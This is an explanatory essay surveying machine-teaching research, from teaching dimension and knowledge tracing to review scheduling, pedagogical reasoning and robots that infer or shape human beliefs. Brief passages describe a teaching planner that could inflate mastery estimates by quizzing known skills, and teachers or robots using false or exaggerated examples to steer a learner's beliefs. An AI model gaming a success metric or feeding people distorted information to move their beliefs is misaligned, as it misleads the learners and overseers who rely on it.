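The AI in Guan and colleagues' model taught a doctor by choosing which test results to display. It had the right coefficients and a model of how the doctor would learn from each result, but it could not tell the doctor the coefficients directly. Computer scientists call this problem *machine teaching*. It is the reverse of learning a rule from examples, because the teacher starts with the rule and looks for the examples that will most efficiently lead a particular learner to it.

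*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart but can't put that ability directly into a student's head, so she has to choose rock samples to show. If she has a good model of how students learn from samples, a program can use it to choose them for her.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

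Suppose 1,000 photographs of fruit are arranged in order of ripeness, and a learner wants to know where "ripe" begins. The learner knows that a single cut separates the unripe fruit from the ripe fruit. If examples arrive at random, the learner can only place the cut somewhere between the ripest fruit labeled "unripe" and the least ripe fruit labeled "ripe". Zhu and colleagues explain that this gap shrinks roughly as 1/n after n examples, so locating the cut to within a thousandth of the range takes on the order of 1,000 random examples.

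A learner who can ask about any photograph should start in the middle. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who knows that the cut falls between photographs 500 and 501 needs to show only those two, with their labels. With a million photographs, the teacher would still need two examples, while the learner would need 20 questions.

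This works only if the learner can tell neighbouring items apart. Suppose a person misjudges each item's position by about 10 places (one standard deviation). Item 500 will then seem riper than item 501 about 47 per cent of the time, and they will learn almost nothing from the perfect pair. They would confuse items 481 and 520 only 0.3 per cent of the time, and placing the cut halfway between those two would still put it in the right place. So the best examples for a person may be much easier to tell apart than those for a program.

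The examples can also be a robot's own actions. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that delivers packages and avoids mud unless the detour is too long. The person knows that the robot's reward depends on distance and mud, but not how much weight each has. Suppose the person assumes that the robot always takes its best route. If it takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the person can infer that crossing mud reduces the reward more than two extra steps do. If it crosses another patch when the detour would have taken four extra steps, the person can infer that crossing mud reduces the reward less than four extra steps do. The two demonstrations bracket the weight as the two photographs bracket the cut.

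### Teaching dimension

In 1995 Goldman and Kearns proposed a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept the learner considers possible. The *teaching dimension* of a concept c within a class C is the size of its smallest teaching set:

TD(c) = min { size of D : c is the only concept in C that fits every example in D }

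The teaching dimension of a whole class is that of its hardest member. For the cuts in the row of fruit, it is two.

The teaching dimension can be large even when every concept is simple. Suppose a learner has 100 mushrooms and knows that at most one is poisonous. Teaching them that number 37 is poisonous takes one example, but teaching them that all the mushrooms are safe takes 100, because any mushroom the teacher leaves out might be the poisonous one. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples, is only 1 for the mushrooms. Zhu and colleagues point out that the teaching dimension can be far above or below this measure.

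The definition assumes a learner who drops a concept only when an example contradicts it and has no preference among those that remain. Many learning rules do have preferences, and a teacher can use them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a program that separates two groups of points by the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from both. With one point in each group, this boundary always crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle. Two examples are therefore enough to teach any such boundary, however many dimensions the points have. A learner who was free to pick any boundary between the two points would need more. (People who expect a teacher to choose helpful examples can get by with fewer, as the next section explains.)

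### Balancing cost against error

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem as an optimisation:

choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

D is the set of examples, Learn is the learning rule, and θ̂ is the learner's resulting internal state. The teaching risk measures how far θ̂ is from the target, or how many mistakes the learner would make on a test. The teaching cost may be the number of examples, but it can also give more weight to examples that take more effort to absorb. A larger η makes the teacher accept more error to save effort.

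The teacher can instead fix a maximum risk and minimise the cost, or fix a budget, such as a 20-minute lesson, and minimise the risk. Teaching dimension is the special case in which the risk must be zero and every example costs the same.

The problem is easy to state but often very hard to solve. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pictures from 100, and to judge each choice the teacher has to work out what the learner would conclude from it. Even simple versions are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

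Because the learning rule sits inside the teacher's problem, the best examples for one learner can mislead another. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who estimates θ in the relation y = θx but shrinks the estimate towards zero. After one example (x, y), the estimate is

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If the true θ is 1 and λ is 1, the accurate example (1, 1) produces an estimate of only 0.5. The teacher can correct for this by showing (1, 2), which produces exactly 1. But a learner with λ = 2 would get 2/3 from that same example.

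The example (1, 2) is false, since y should be 1. It exaggerates, like the extra push in the robot arm example. Zhu and colleagues note that using false labels may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher could show (10, 10), which leads the first learner to 0.99 and the second to 0.98, so a teacher gains little from lying when such examples are available. Knowing λ also matters less when x is large.

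In a classroom, everyone sees the same examples. If the only available x is 1, no value of y will teach both of these learners correctly. A teacher who wants to limit the worst error should show y = 2.4, which leads one learner to estimate 1.2 and the other 0.8. To minimise the average error instead, the teacher has to know how common each kind of learner is.

### One example at a time

So far the teacher has chosen the whole set of examples in advance, but many learners change after each example. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who picks each new example based on the learner's current performance. The aim is to bring the learner to the target quickly, rather than to find the smallest set of examples.

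Their learners use iterative algorithms, of which the most common is *gradient descent*. After each example, such a learner changes its estimate a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For y = θx and a squared error, one update is

θ ← θ − α·x·(θx − y)

where α is the learning rate. If the examples are accurate, each update multiplies the gap between θ and the true value by 1 − αx². With α = 0.1, an example with x = 1 leaves 90 per cent of the gap, and the learner needs 44 such examples to get within 1 per cent of the original gap. With x = 3, each example leaves only 10 per cent, so two will do. With x = 5, the multiplier is −1.5, so the learner overshoots and ends up further away than before. A teacher who knows α can pick the most useful example, while one who doesn't may pick a harmful one.

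Liu and colleagues prove that well-chosen sequences can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, and they confirm this in experiments that used programs as learners and several kinds of data, including real images. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) points out that the teacher in the basic version knows almost everything about the learner. It describes its own method as only a stepping stone towards teaching a learner whose workings are unknown.

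People also forget. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) studies how to teach crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, on the assumption that their memory of earlier examples decays exponentially. If each new example halves the weight of all the earlier ones, an example retains about 3 per cent of its original weight after five more. A teacher therefore cannot rely on showing a good set of examples once in any order, but has to show the important ones late or repeat them. In the row of fruit, showing the two photographs side by side would be safer than showing them an hour apart.

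Order matters for other reasons too. Zhu and colleagues mention that the perceptron, a simple type of neural network, has much better guarantees on learning speed if it sees examples far from the boundary before those close to it. This suggests moving from easy to difficult, but the near-optimal teachers in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* went back and forth between levels of difficulty. In that paper, the teacher sets the difficulty of a task for a simulated student who learns by updating values. It sees only the student's successes and failures, and has to infer the values, the learning rate and any built-in biases. After each stage it can raise the difficulty, lower it or keep it the same.

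### Teaching when the learner's knowledge is hidden

That teacher faces a partially observed decision process, like the planner for the robot arm. The connection with teaching dates back to 1960, when Ronald Howard published both a founding text on Markov decision processes and a two-page paper suggesting that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. His student Richard Smallwood tested a teaching machine based on this principle in 1962, and Smallwood's student Edward Sondik later developed the general theory of planning with hidden states.

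Rafferty and colleagues (2016) applied the theory to concept learning in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*. (POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process".) In one task, people saw sums such as A + B = 1 and had to work out which number from 0 to 5 each of six letters stood for. In the other, they had to identify a set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as the multiples of 7 or the numbers from 64 to 83.

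The planner has three kinds of action. An *example* gives the person a fact. A *quiz* asks a question without revealing the answer, so only the planner learns from it. A *question with feedback* lets both learn but takes longer. In the letter task, people took about 7 seconds on an example, 6.6 on a quiz and 12 on a question with feedback. The planner tries to minimise the total time until the person passes a test.

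To predict the effect of an action, the planner needs a learner model, and Rafferty and colleagues compared three:

- The *memoryless* learner holds one guess about the whole answer. If a new example contradicts the guess, they switch to any answer that fits the new example, and forget all the earlier ones.
- The *learner with memory* also holds one guess, but a new guess has to fit the last two examples as well as the present one.
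- The *continuous* learner spreads probability over all the possible answers and removes those that an example contradicts, much like a Bayesian.

The differences show up after two examples. There are 720 ways to assign the six numbers to the letters. The example A + B = 1 leaves 48 of them, and A + C = 2 then leaves 6, all with A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2. A learner with memory and a continuous learner will now have these three letters right. A memoryless learner will have them right only 23 per cent of the time, because a new guess that fits the second example usually breaks the first.

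In all three models, the person sometimes gives a random answer and sometimes ignores an example. Rafferty and colleagues used control experiments with people to estimate how often each lapse happens.

| Learner model | A, B and C right after two examples, without lapses | Examples ignored, letter task | Examples ignored, number task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 23% | 15% | 25% |
| With memory | 100% | 34% | 18% |
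| Continuous | 100% | 14% | 21% |

In the letter task, the rate of ignored examples is more than twice as high under the model with memory as under the other two. This lapse rate probably compensates for errors elsewhere in the model, so it is not a reliable measure of inattention.

The planner can't consider every possible course of a lesson, so it samples a few items, simulates each kind of action with them, and predicts the person's possible answers, usually two actions ahead. It then adds a rough estimate of the time still needed, based on the chance that the person does not yet know the answer.

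In the experiments with people, this kind of planning could speed up learning in both tasks. The planned lessons were generally faster than random ones, but no single learner model gave a policy that beat the simpler methods on every task. Part of the advantage over random lessons arose because the planners in the first letter experiment never used questions with feedback, the slowest action, while the random lessons contained many of them. Rafferty and colleagues therefore added a random policy without feedback as a fairer comparison.

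Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the method and repeated the simulations, but not the experiments with people. They paired each policy with each type of simulated learner and ran every pair 50 times. Their results for the letter task mostly matched the original. In the number task, the planned lessons beat the random ones but had no clear advantage over a much simpler policy, which always shows the example that most reduces a continuous learner's uncertainty. That policy includes no quizzes, so it can't detect misunderstandings. Its similar performance suggests that the time spent on quizzes gave the planner little benefit in these tasks.

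Brückner and Nioche also counted failures, meaning learners who had not passed after 40 rounds of teaching. The memoryless learners often failed. The planner that assumed a continuous learner tended to overestimate what its learners knew, and it did not detect the mismatch.

### Keeping track of a pupil's skills

School subjects are too large for a planner to list every possible state of a pupil's mind, so tutoring programs usually divide a subject into skills and treat each as either known or unknown. Corbett and Anderson's *knowledge tracing*, from 1995, is the classic model of this kind. It has four parameters for each skill: the chance that a pupil knows it at the start, the chance of learning it at each practice question, the chance of a *slip* (a wrong answer despite knowing the skill) and the chance of a *guess* (a right answer without knowing it).

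Suppose the starting chance is 0.3, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(known | correct) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.05. If the pupil also had a 0.15 chance of learning from the question itself, the estimate after a correct answer rises to 0.71. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.93 and then 0.99. With true-or-false questions, where half of all guesses succeed, the first correct answer would raise the estimate to only 0.44 before allowing for learning.

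Only the planner uses Bayes' rule here. The pupil's learning rule is a 15 per cent chance of jumping from not knowing to knowing, and the pupil's choice rule consists of slips and guesses.

Many tutors use the estimate for *mastery learning*, in which a pupil keeps practising a skill until the estimated probability that they have learned it reaches, say, 95 per cent. Knowledge tracing is one of the few models of human learning in everyday use. Developers have used it for decades in intelligent tutoring systems, which include the Cognitive Tutors. According to *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2021), schools in the United States widely use those tutors for mathematics, alongside ordinary classroom activities. The tutors set complex problems and give hints and feedback on each step.

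In mastery learning, the program succeeds when its estimate of the probability that the pupil knows a skill passes 95 per cent. That estimate can rise without the pupil learning anything, so a planner that maximised the number of skills over the threshold could do well by testing pupils on things they already knew. Real tutoring programs avoid this partly because the fixed order of their lessons leaves little room for it.

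The model also leaves out forgetting. If the pupil in the example reaches 0.99, goes on a long holiday and then gets a question wrong, the program will still put the chance that they know the skill at about 0.9, and treat the error as a slip. The model also gives every pupil the same chance of learning from each question, so it doesn't allow for pupils who cannot learn from the questions on offer. Beck and Gong showed in 2013 that mastery learning can leave such pupils "wheel-spinning", doing question after question on a skill they never acquire. A teacher might be able to help these pupils, but a better estimate of whether they know the skill would not.

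### Timing reviews

For vocabulary and other separate facts, forgetting is the main thing to model. A common formula gives each fact a *half-life*:

probability of recall = 2^(−delay / half-life)

If a word has a half-life of four days, a learner has an 84 per cent chance of remembering it after one day, 50 per cent after four and 25 per cent after eight. In 2016, Settles and Meeder estimated such half-lives for users of Duolingo, a language-learning app.

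The formula predicts forgetting between reviews, but a planner also needs a rule for how each review changes the half-life, and the schedule depends almost entirely on that rule. Psychologists have known since Ebbinghaus's work in 1885 that people remember more when they spread repetitions out, so the model has to make a review more valuable after a longer delay. If every review doubled the half-life regardless of timing, five reviews in one evening would raise it from four days to 128, and cramming would be the ideal way to study. One simple alternative would multiply the half-life by 1 + 3 × (1 − probability of recall). With a half-life of four days, an immediate repetition would then achieve nothing, a review after one day would multiply the half-life by about 1.5, and a review after four days would multiply it by 2.5. The planner would have to weigh the larger gain from waiting against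 the greater risk that the person had forgotten the word in the meantime.

Richard Atkinson tested a planner of this type in 1972, on people learning German words. His model classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. A temporarily learned word could become unlearned again. The planner was supposed to maximise the number of permanently learned words, which Atkinson measured with a delayed test. Looking far ahead was too difficult to compute, so at each step the planner chose the word most likely to become permanently learned after one more showing. People who studied on this schedule did 108 per cent better than those who saw the words in random order, and people who chose the words themselves did 53 per cent better.

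Later planners used richer models of memory and sometimes beat Atkinson's. Zhu and colleagues describe a system by Lindsey and colleagues (2014) that fits such a model to each student by pooling everyone's answers. It uses the pooled data to estimate how difficult each item is and how students differ, so its schedules improve as more students use it. Its personalised reviews did better than two fixed schedules, one of which also spaced out its reviews. *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget* instead estimates the parameters of one person's memory during the lesson and uses them to plan what to teach next.

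Another approach, which Zhu and colleagues also mention, treats memory as a continuous random process and uses control theory to calculate when to review. Tabibian and colleagues used this approach in 2017, but they evaluated their schedules on records of past learners rather than assigning them to new students. Such records are weak evidence for comparing schedules, since learners who happen to review at the recommended times may also be more diligent.

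### When an optimised order beats a sensible one

Between the 1960s and the end of 2018, researchers ran about 40 controlled experiments in which they fitted a model or a teaching policy to data from students and compared the resulting lessons with one or more alternatives. In just over half of the experiments, these lessons were significantly better than every alternative. The gains were often large, at 0.8 standard deviations or more.

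The success rate depended heavily on what the planner had to arrange. Optimised schedules won in 11 of 14 experiments on vocabulary and similar pairs. Both experiments that found no difference used a learner model with no forgetting, which gives a planner no reason to space reviews. In a 1969 experiment by Laubsch, a schedule based on that model was not significantly better than random, but one based on a better model was. The only optimised schedule that lost was Atkinson's, which was beaten by another adaptive schedule. The winner used a more detailed psychological model with parameters the researchers had set by hand, so a good theory evidently mattered more in that experiment than fitting the model closely to data.

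Planners had much less success with material in which one topic builds on another, such as fractions. In those experiments, no planner clearly beat all the alternatives. There is no equivalent of the spacing effect for predicting which order should help, and a pupil's readiness for a topic may depend on everything they have done before, so a model needs far more data. In ten further experiments, the planner kept the content fixed and chose the type of activity, such as studying a worked solution or solving a problem. Four found a clear benefit, and another four found a benefit only for weaker students.

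These numbers overstate the planners' advantage, because many of the alternatives were weak. Of the experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 71 per cent compared the optimised lessons only with a random order or with other policies that had no record of success. Of those that found no benefit, 35 per cent did so. Psychologists already know that beginners gain more from studying worked solutions and experts gain more from solving problems, so a teacher could simply start with solutions and move on to problems. Most of the ten experiments on types of activity did not compare the planner with a rule like that. Even for vocabulary, researchers have rarely compared their planners with the methods that flashcard programs already use, such as the Leitner system, which shows a card less often after each correct answer and more often after a mistake.

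However, a random order can work reasonably well. It spaces vocabulary fairly evenly, and a random mixture of worked solutions and problems gives students some of both. Doing better than a random order can be a real achievement, but it doesn't show that a school would gain by replacing a well-designed course with an optimised one.

The benefits were also harder to find in classrooms. Of 15 classroom experiments, three found a clear advantage and four found an advantage for weaker students only. Pupils start with different knowledge and learn from other lessons as well, and the planner observes neither. In the laboratory, most participants were meeting the material for the first time and had no other source for it, so there were fewer sources of error in the learner model.

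A planner in a real course may also have objectives besides learning. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports a system for online courses that learns which activities to assign without earlier data on the course or a list of the skills it teaches. The system compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. That is a reasonable standard for a course that people can leave at any time, but a good overall result does not mean that people learned more.

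Checking a policy in simulation first does not remove the risk. Researchers working on a tutor for fractions found no significant benefit in an initial experiment, then chose a new policy that several learner models predicted would help (a later section discusses this kind of check). It didn't help either. They later concluded that this was probably because the new pupils were quite different from those whose data they had used to fit the models, and because the policy presented problems in a very different order from the one in that data.

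## Learners who know they are being taught

The learners in the previous section take each example as a fact and don't ask why the teacher chose it. People often learn from the choice as well. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who picks examples that will lead the learner to the truth, and a learner who knows that the teacher does this:

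P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is a set of examples, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The teacher of h favours examples that would make the learner believe h more strongly. The number α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the true examples, and as α grows, the teacher settles on the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the source of the evidence.

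Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes examples are random, work out how a teacher would choose examples for that learner, then work out what a learner would believe if they expected the teacher to choose that way, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose rule 1 allows only item A, rule 2 allows A or B, and a learner thinks the rules are equally likely. If the learner sees A and assumes it was chosen at random from the allowed items, A had a probability of 1 under rule 1 and 1/2 under rule 2, so rule 1 now has a probability of 2/3. A teacher who wants to convey rule 2 to this learner would raise its probability to 1 by showing B, but lower it to 1/3 by showing A. With α = 1, the teacher therefore shows B with probability 3/4. For a learner who expects this, A has a probability of only 1/4 under rule 2, so seeing A raises the probability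 of rule 1 to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 6/7, then 8/9, and eventually close to 1.

This can let a learner manage with fewer examples than the teaching dimension requires. Teaching someone that all of 100 mushrooms were safe took 100 examples. If the learner expects a very selective teacher, one safe mushroom is enough, because that teacher would have shown a poisonous one if there were one. With α = 1, the gain is tiny. If all 101 possibilities were equally likely at first, the chance that all the mushrooms are safe after seeing one safe mushroom is about 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the teacher chose at random.

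### Teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In one, 73 students played a game about rectangles on a board. Eighteen began as teachers and marked points to help someone else locate each rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were near its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

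In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some believed that a teacher had selected the lines, and others believed that the lines were a random sample. Those who believed a teacher had selected them accepted a narrower range of lengths. This is the cleanest evidence for the learner's equation, because the experimenters varied what they told people about the selection independently of how they actually chose the lines.

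In the third experiment, students acted as teachers, choosing which of three variables to switch on to show someone how the variables were causally connected. Their choices closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

### What a teacher leaves out

The equations also imply that a learner should draw conclusions from what a teacher doesn't show. Suppose an adult demonstrates a toy but never touches one button, and a child thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the button does something. If the adult was just playing, the child learns nothing about the button.

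Now suppose the adult is teaching, with α = 1. If the button works, pressing it would make the child certain that it does, while leaving it alone would keep the child's belief at 0.1. The teacher therefore leaves it alone only 9 per cent of the time (0.1/1.1). If the button does nothing, the child's belief in the truth is 0.9 even if the teacher leaves it alone, so the teacher does that 47 per cent of the time (0.9/1.9). The teacher is about five times as likely to leave a dead button alone as a working one, so a child who sees the button left alone should lower the chance that it works from 10 to about 2 per cent.

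*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this prediction on 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. The toy could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection, but none of these functions was obvious. In the first group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to do something. In the third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and the fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then left each child to play.

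| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same squeak and heard the same introduction, but had no reason to think the adult had finished. The statistical tests compared the complete lesson with the other three groups combined, and the difference in playing time between the complete-lesson and accidental groups was small.

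In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult. The model predicts this because a teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already knows, and a child can assume that another child knows about as much as they do.

A planner therefore has to consider what people will infer from whatever it omits. A program that saves time by demonstrating only a robot's three most common commands may lead people to think there are no others. In Guan and colleagues' model, a doctor learns nothing about a test that the AI hides, but a real doctor who thinks the AI shows the most useful tests might conclude that the hidden ones don't matter. General encouragement may not prevent this. The adult in the museum invited every child to figure out how the toy worked, and those who had seen the complete lesson still found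 less. Telling people that the lesson is incomplete seems more promising, though Bonawitz and colleagues did not test it.

### When the person is the teacher

A robot can also be the learner and infer what a person wants by watching them. Programs that do this through *inverse reinforcement learning* usually assume the person is just doing the task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people act differently when they want to teach. The researchers applied the teacher's equation to demonstrations, with a path in place of d and the rewards in place of h, and ran two experiments with 60 people each.

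In the first experiment, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner which goal was correct took a path that pointed clearly to it on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. In the second, tile colours were either safe or lost people points. People who were demonstrating the task made detours across the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were only doing it. A standard algorithm learned the true rewards better from these demonstrations, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts at the task.

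A robot might learn still more by expecting people to teach, but it could also be wrong about them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person *literal* if they just do the task and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that would inform a robot that takes the person to be literal. In the two-rule example, the person shows an item and the robot infers the rule. The table gives the average squared error, where the error is one minus the probability that the robot assigns to the true rule.

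| Person | Robot assumes a literal person | Robot assumes a pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Pedagogic | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four results holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. A robot that responds optimally to a correct assumption about the person does at least as well as one with a wrong assumption, which gives the order within each row. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well as a literal one when the robot expects a literal person. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

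This doesn't yet make the literal assumption the better choice, because a robot can't choose its user. Much of the gap between 0.111 and 0.180 arises because teachers are more informative whatever the robot assumes. In the table, a robot that expects a teacher does better by 0.011 with a pedagogic person and worse by 0.013 with a literal one, so expecting a teacher is the better choice if more than about 55 per cent of people teach.

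Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment to two robots, one that interpreted them as teaching and one that interpreted them literally. Even with people who were trying to teach, the first robot did slightly worse, although the difference was not significant. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly. This is partly because only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fitted that model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the first robot's accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

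A more accurate model of the person didn't help either. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no better. Milli and Dragan give an example of how this can happen. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1, but the robot starts by treating them as equally likely. People take an ambiguous action a third of the time whichever goal they have, so a robot with the right probabilities for the action learns nothing about the goal from seeing it. If the robot wrongly assumes that people with goal 2 take the action two thirds of the time, it predicts behaviour worse but correctly concludes that goal 2 is twice as likely, because this error cancels out the error in its prior.

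A robot might do better with a model based on how people actually teach. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) examines how people taught text-matching patterns by giving examples that did or did not match. They gave examples in clusters that can greatly help a learner. The paper uses this behaviour to add reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning algorithm, and describes the result as a proof of concept.

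### Assistance in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make a new case for robots that expect people to signal their goals. They build up a hierarchy of players:

- H0 is a person who acts as if working alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the person is H0.
- H2 is a person who predicts how R1 will respond to each action and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is a robot that assumes the person is H2.

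In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose R1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the person wants the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. This is the two-rule example again, since H0 has to place a side block for the wide shape but could place either block for the tall one. If the wide shape starts with probability b, the side block raises that to 2b/(1 + b), which is 1/3 here. R1 therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, R1 would have added the side block and completed the same shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the wide shape, however reliably they act.

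H2 puts a block on top when they want the tall shape, because R1 is then certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. If H2 is perfectly consistent, a side block can only mean the wide shape, and R3 completes that shape whatever it believed beforehand. R3's inference depends heavily on H2's consistency. Under the paper's formulas, with b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for R1, R3 assigns the wide shape a probability of only 0.31 if H2's β is 1, and 0.71 if it is 5.

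Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 play optimally, so no further levels are needed, if every goal has its own signalling action and signalling doesn't hinder the task. The top block meets the second condition because it suits the tall shape as well as a side block does, but a long detour might not meet it. They tested the method computationally, without human participants.

In reply to Milli and Dragan's worry about robustness, they also argue that even if R3's model is inaccurate, its actions depend more on what the person does, which gives the person more control. This is true in the block example, but only people who know the signal can use that control. Ho, Cushman and colleagues likewise stress that a demonstration carries extra meaning only if both sides understand that the actor wants to convey something. If one person in five wants the wide shape, R1 builds the wrong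 shape 20 per cent of the time. R3 makes no mistakes with H2, but H0 starts the tall shape with a side block half the time. R3 then builds the wide shape, so it is wrong 40 per cent of the time with H0. R3 therefore makes fewer mistakes than R1 only if more than half of its users signal.

### How deeply people reason

These models seem to require a lot of reasoning from people. H2 has to predict a robot that is predicting a person, and Shafto and colleagues' equations continue the same reasoning without limit. Shafto and colleagues agree that working through the levels explicitly would be extremely demanding. They present their equations as a description of the result people reach, possibly by an easier route.

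In Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game, students who had first acted as teachers showed all three of the effects that the model predicted for learners, while students who only learned from a teacher showed two. In their experiment on cause and effect, students who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, and the others showed two. These results give some support to their suggestion that people who have taught remember which examples they would use and don't have to work it out again, but teaching first may also just have made the students think harder about the task.

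The museum experiment provides little evidence about how many rounds of reasoning children do. After one round, they can already conclude that a button the teacher didn't touch probably does nothing, and further rounds only strengthen that conclusion. Children who explore less after a lesson could therefore be doing one round of reasoning, or just trusting teachers to be thorough out of habit.

The number of rounds determines how much a planner should expect a learner to infer from an example. After seeing A once, the learner in the two-rule example might give rule 1 a probability of 2/3, 4/5 or almost 1. A planner that assumes almost 1 may stop teaching too early. To avoid relying on the number of rounds, it can choose a lesson that also works for a learner who assumes the examples are random. Showing A four times raises that learner's probability for rule 1 to 16/17, or about 94 per cent,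 and anyone who expects a helpful teacher will be more confident still.

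## How people learn a robot's behaviour: dynamical-system models

A teacher who picks examples can decide what to show and when, but a robot arm shows its behaviour in every movement it makes while someone steers it. It can change what that person learns only by moving differently.

Suppose the arm lags behind the person's commands, and a single number, whose true value is 1, describes the lag. The person's estimate of this number, m, starts at 0. It follows the learning rule from the drifting arm example, except that on each trial m moves only a fifth of the way towards the lag the person saw.

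If the robot behaves naturally, the person sees a lag of 1 on every trial. Each trial leaves 80 per cent of the error, so after ten trials the error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the robot exaggerates the lag to 5 on the first trial, m jumps to 0.2 × 5 = 1 and no error remains. Two trials with a lag of about 2.8 would also remove the error, with less distortion in each. This assumes that the person moves m a fifth of the way towards the observed lag on each trial. A later section covers what happens if they don't.

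Engineers call a rule like this a *dynamical system*, meaning a state that changes over time in response to inputs. Here the state is m, and the input is the lag the person sees. Control theory has many methods for steering such a system once its equation is known. But a robot interacting with a person doesn't know the equation and can't observe m.

### Inferring a belief that stays put

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied an easier problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, in which the person's belief about the machine is wrong but doesn't change. Someone who steers badly may be making choices that would be sensible if the machine worked as they imagine.

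Recording what the machine did after each command won't reveal this belief, because the record shows the real physics and not what the person expected. Reddy and colleagues instead look for the imagined physics under which the person's commands would have been good choices. They assume a softmax choice rule in which the value of command a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)

Here s′ is the situation the person *expects* to follow, R is the reward for getting there, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts future rewards. The method searches for the physics the person would have to imagine for the observed commands to be most probable.

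Several beliefs may explain the same commands equally well. If a person heading for one target keeps pressing the left arrow, they might believe that the left arrow always takes them straight to the target. Watching them head for other targets rules this out, because one belief then has to explain all their commands. In a simulated grid of 49 squares, where the user mixed up what the arrow keys did, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew. Another simulated user steered as if objects had no inertia, and the method correctly inferred this belief.

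The researchers also have to know what the person is trying to achieve. Inferring the rewards and the beliefs together, with a variant of an earlier algorithm, worked much worse than their method, which learned the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' commands made more sense if they believed the game ran slower than it did and had weaker forces. An assistance program used this inferred belief to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever engine would take it there. With the program, players' success rate rose significantly and they crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

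The result supports the inferred belief but doesn't prove it correct. The program also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could help a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too much work.

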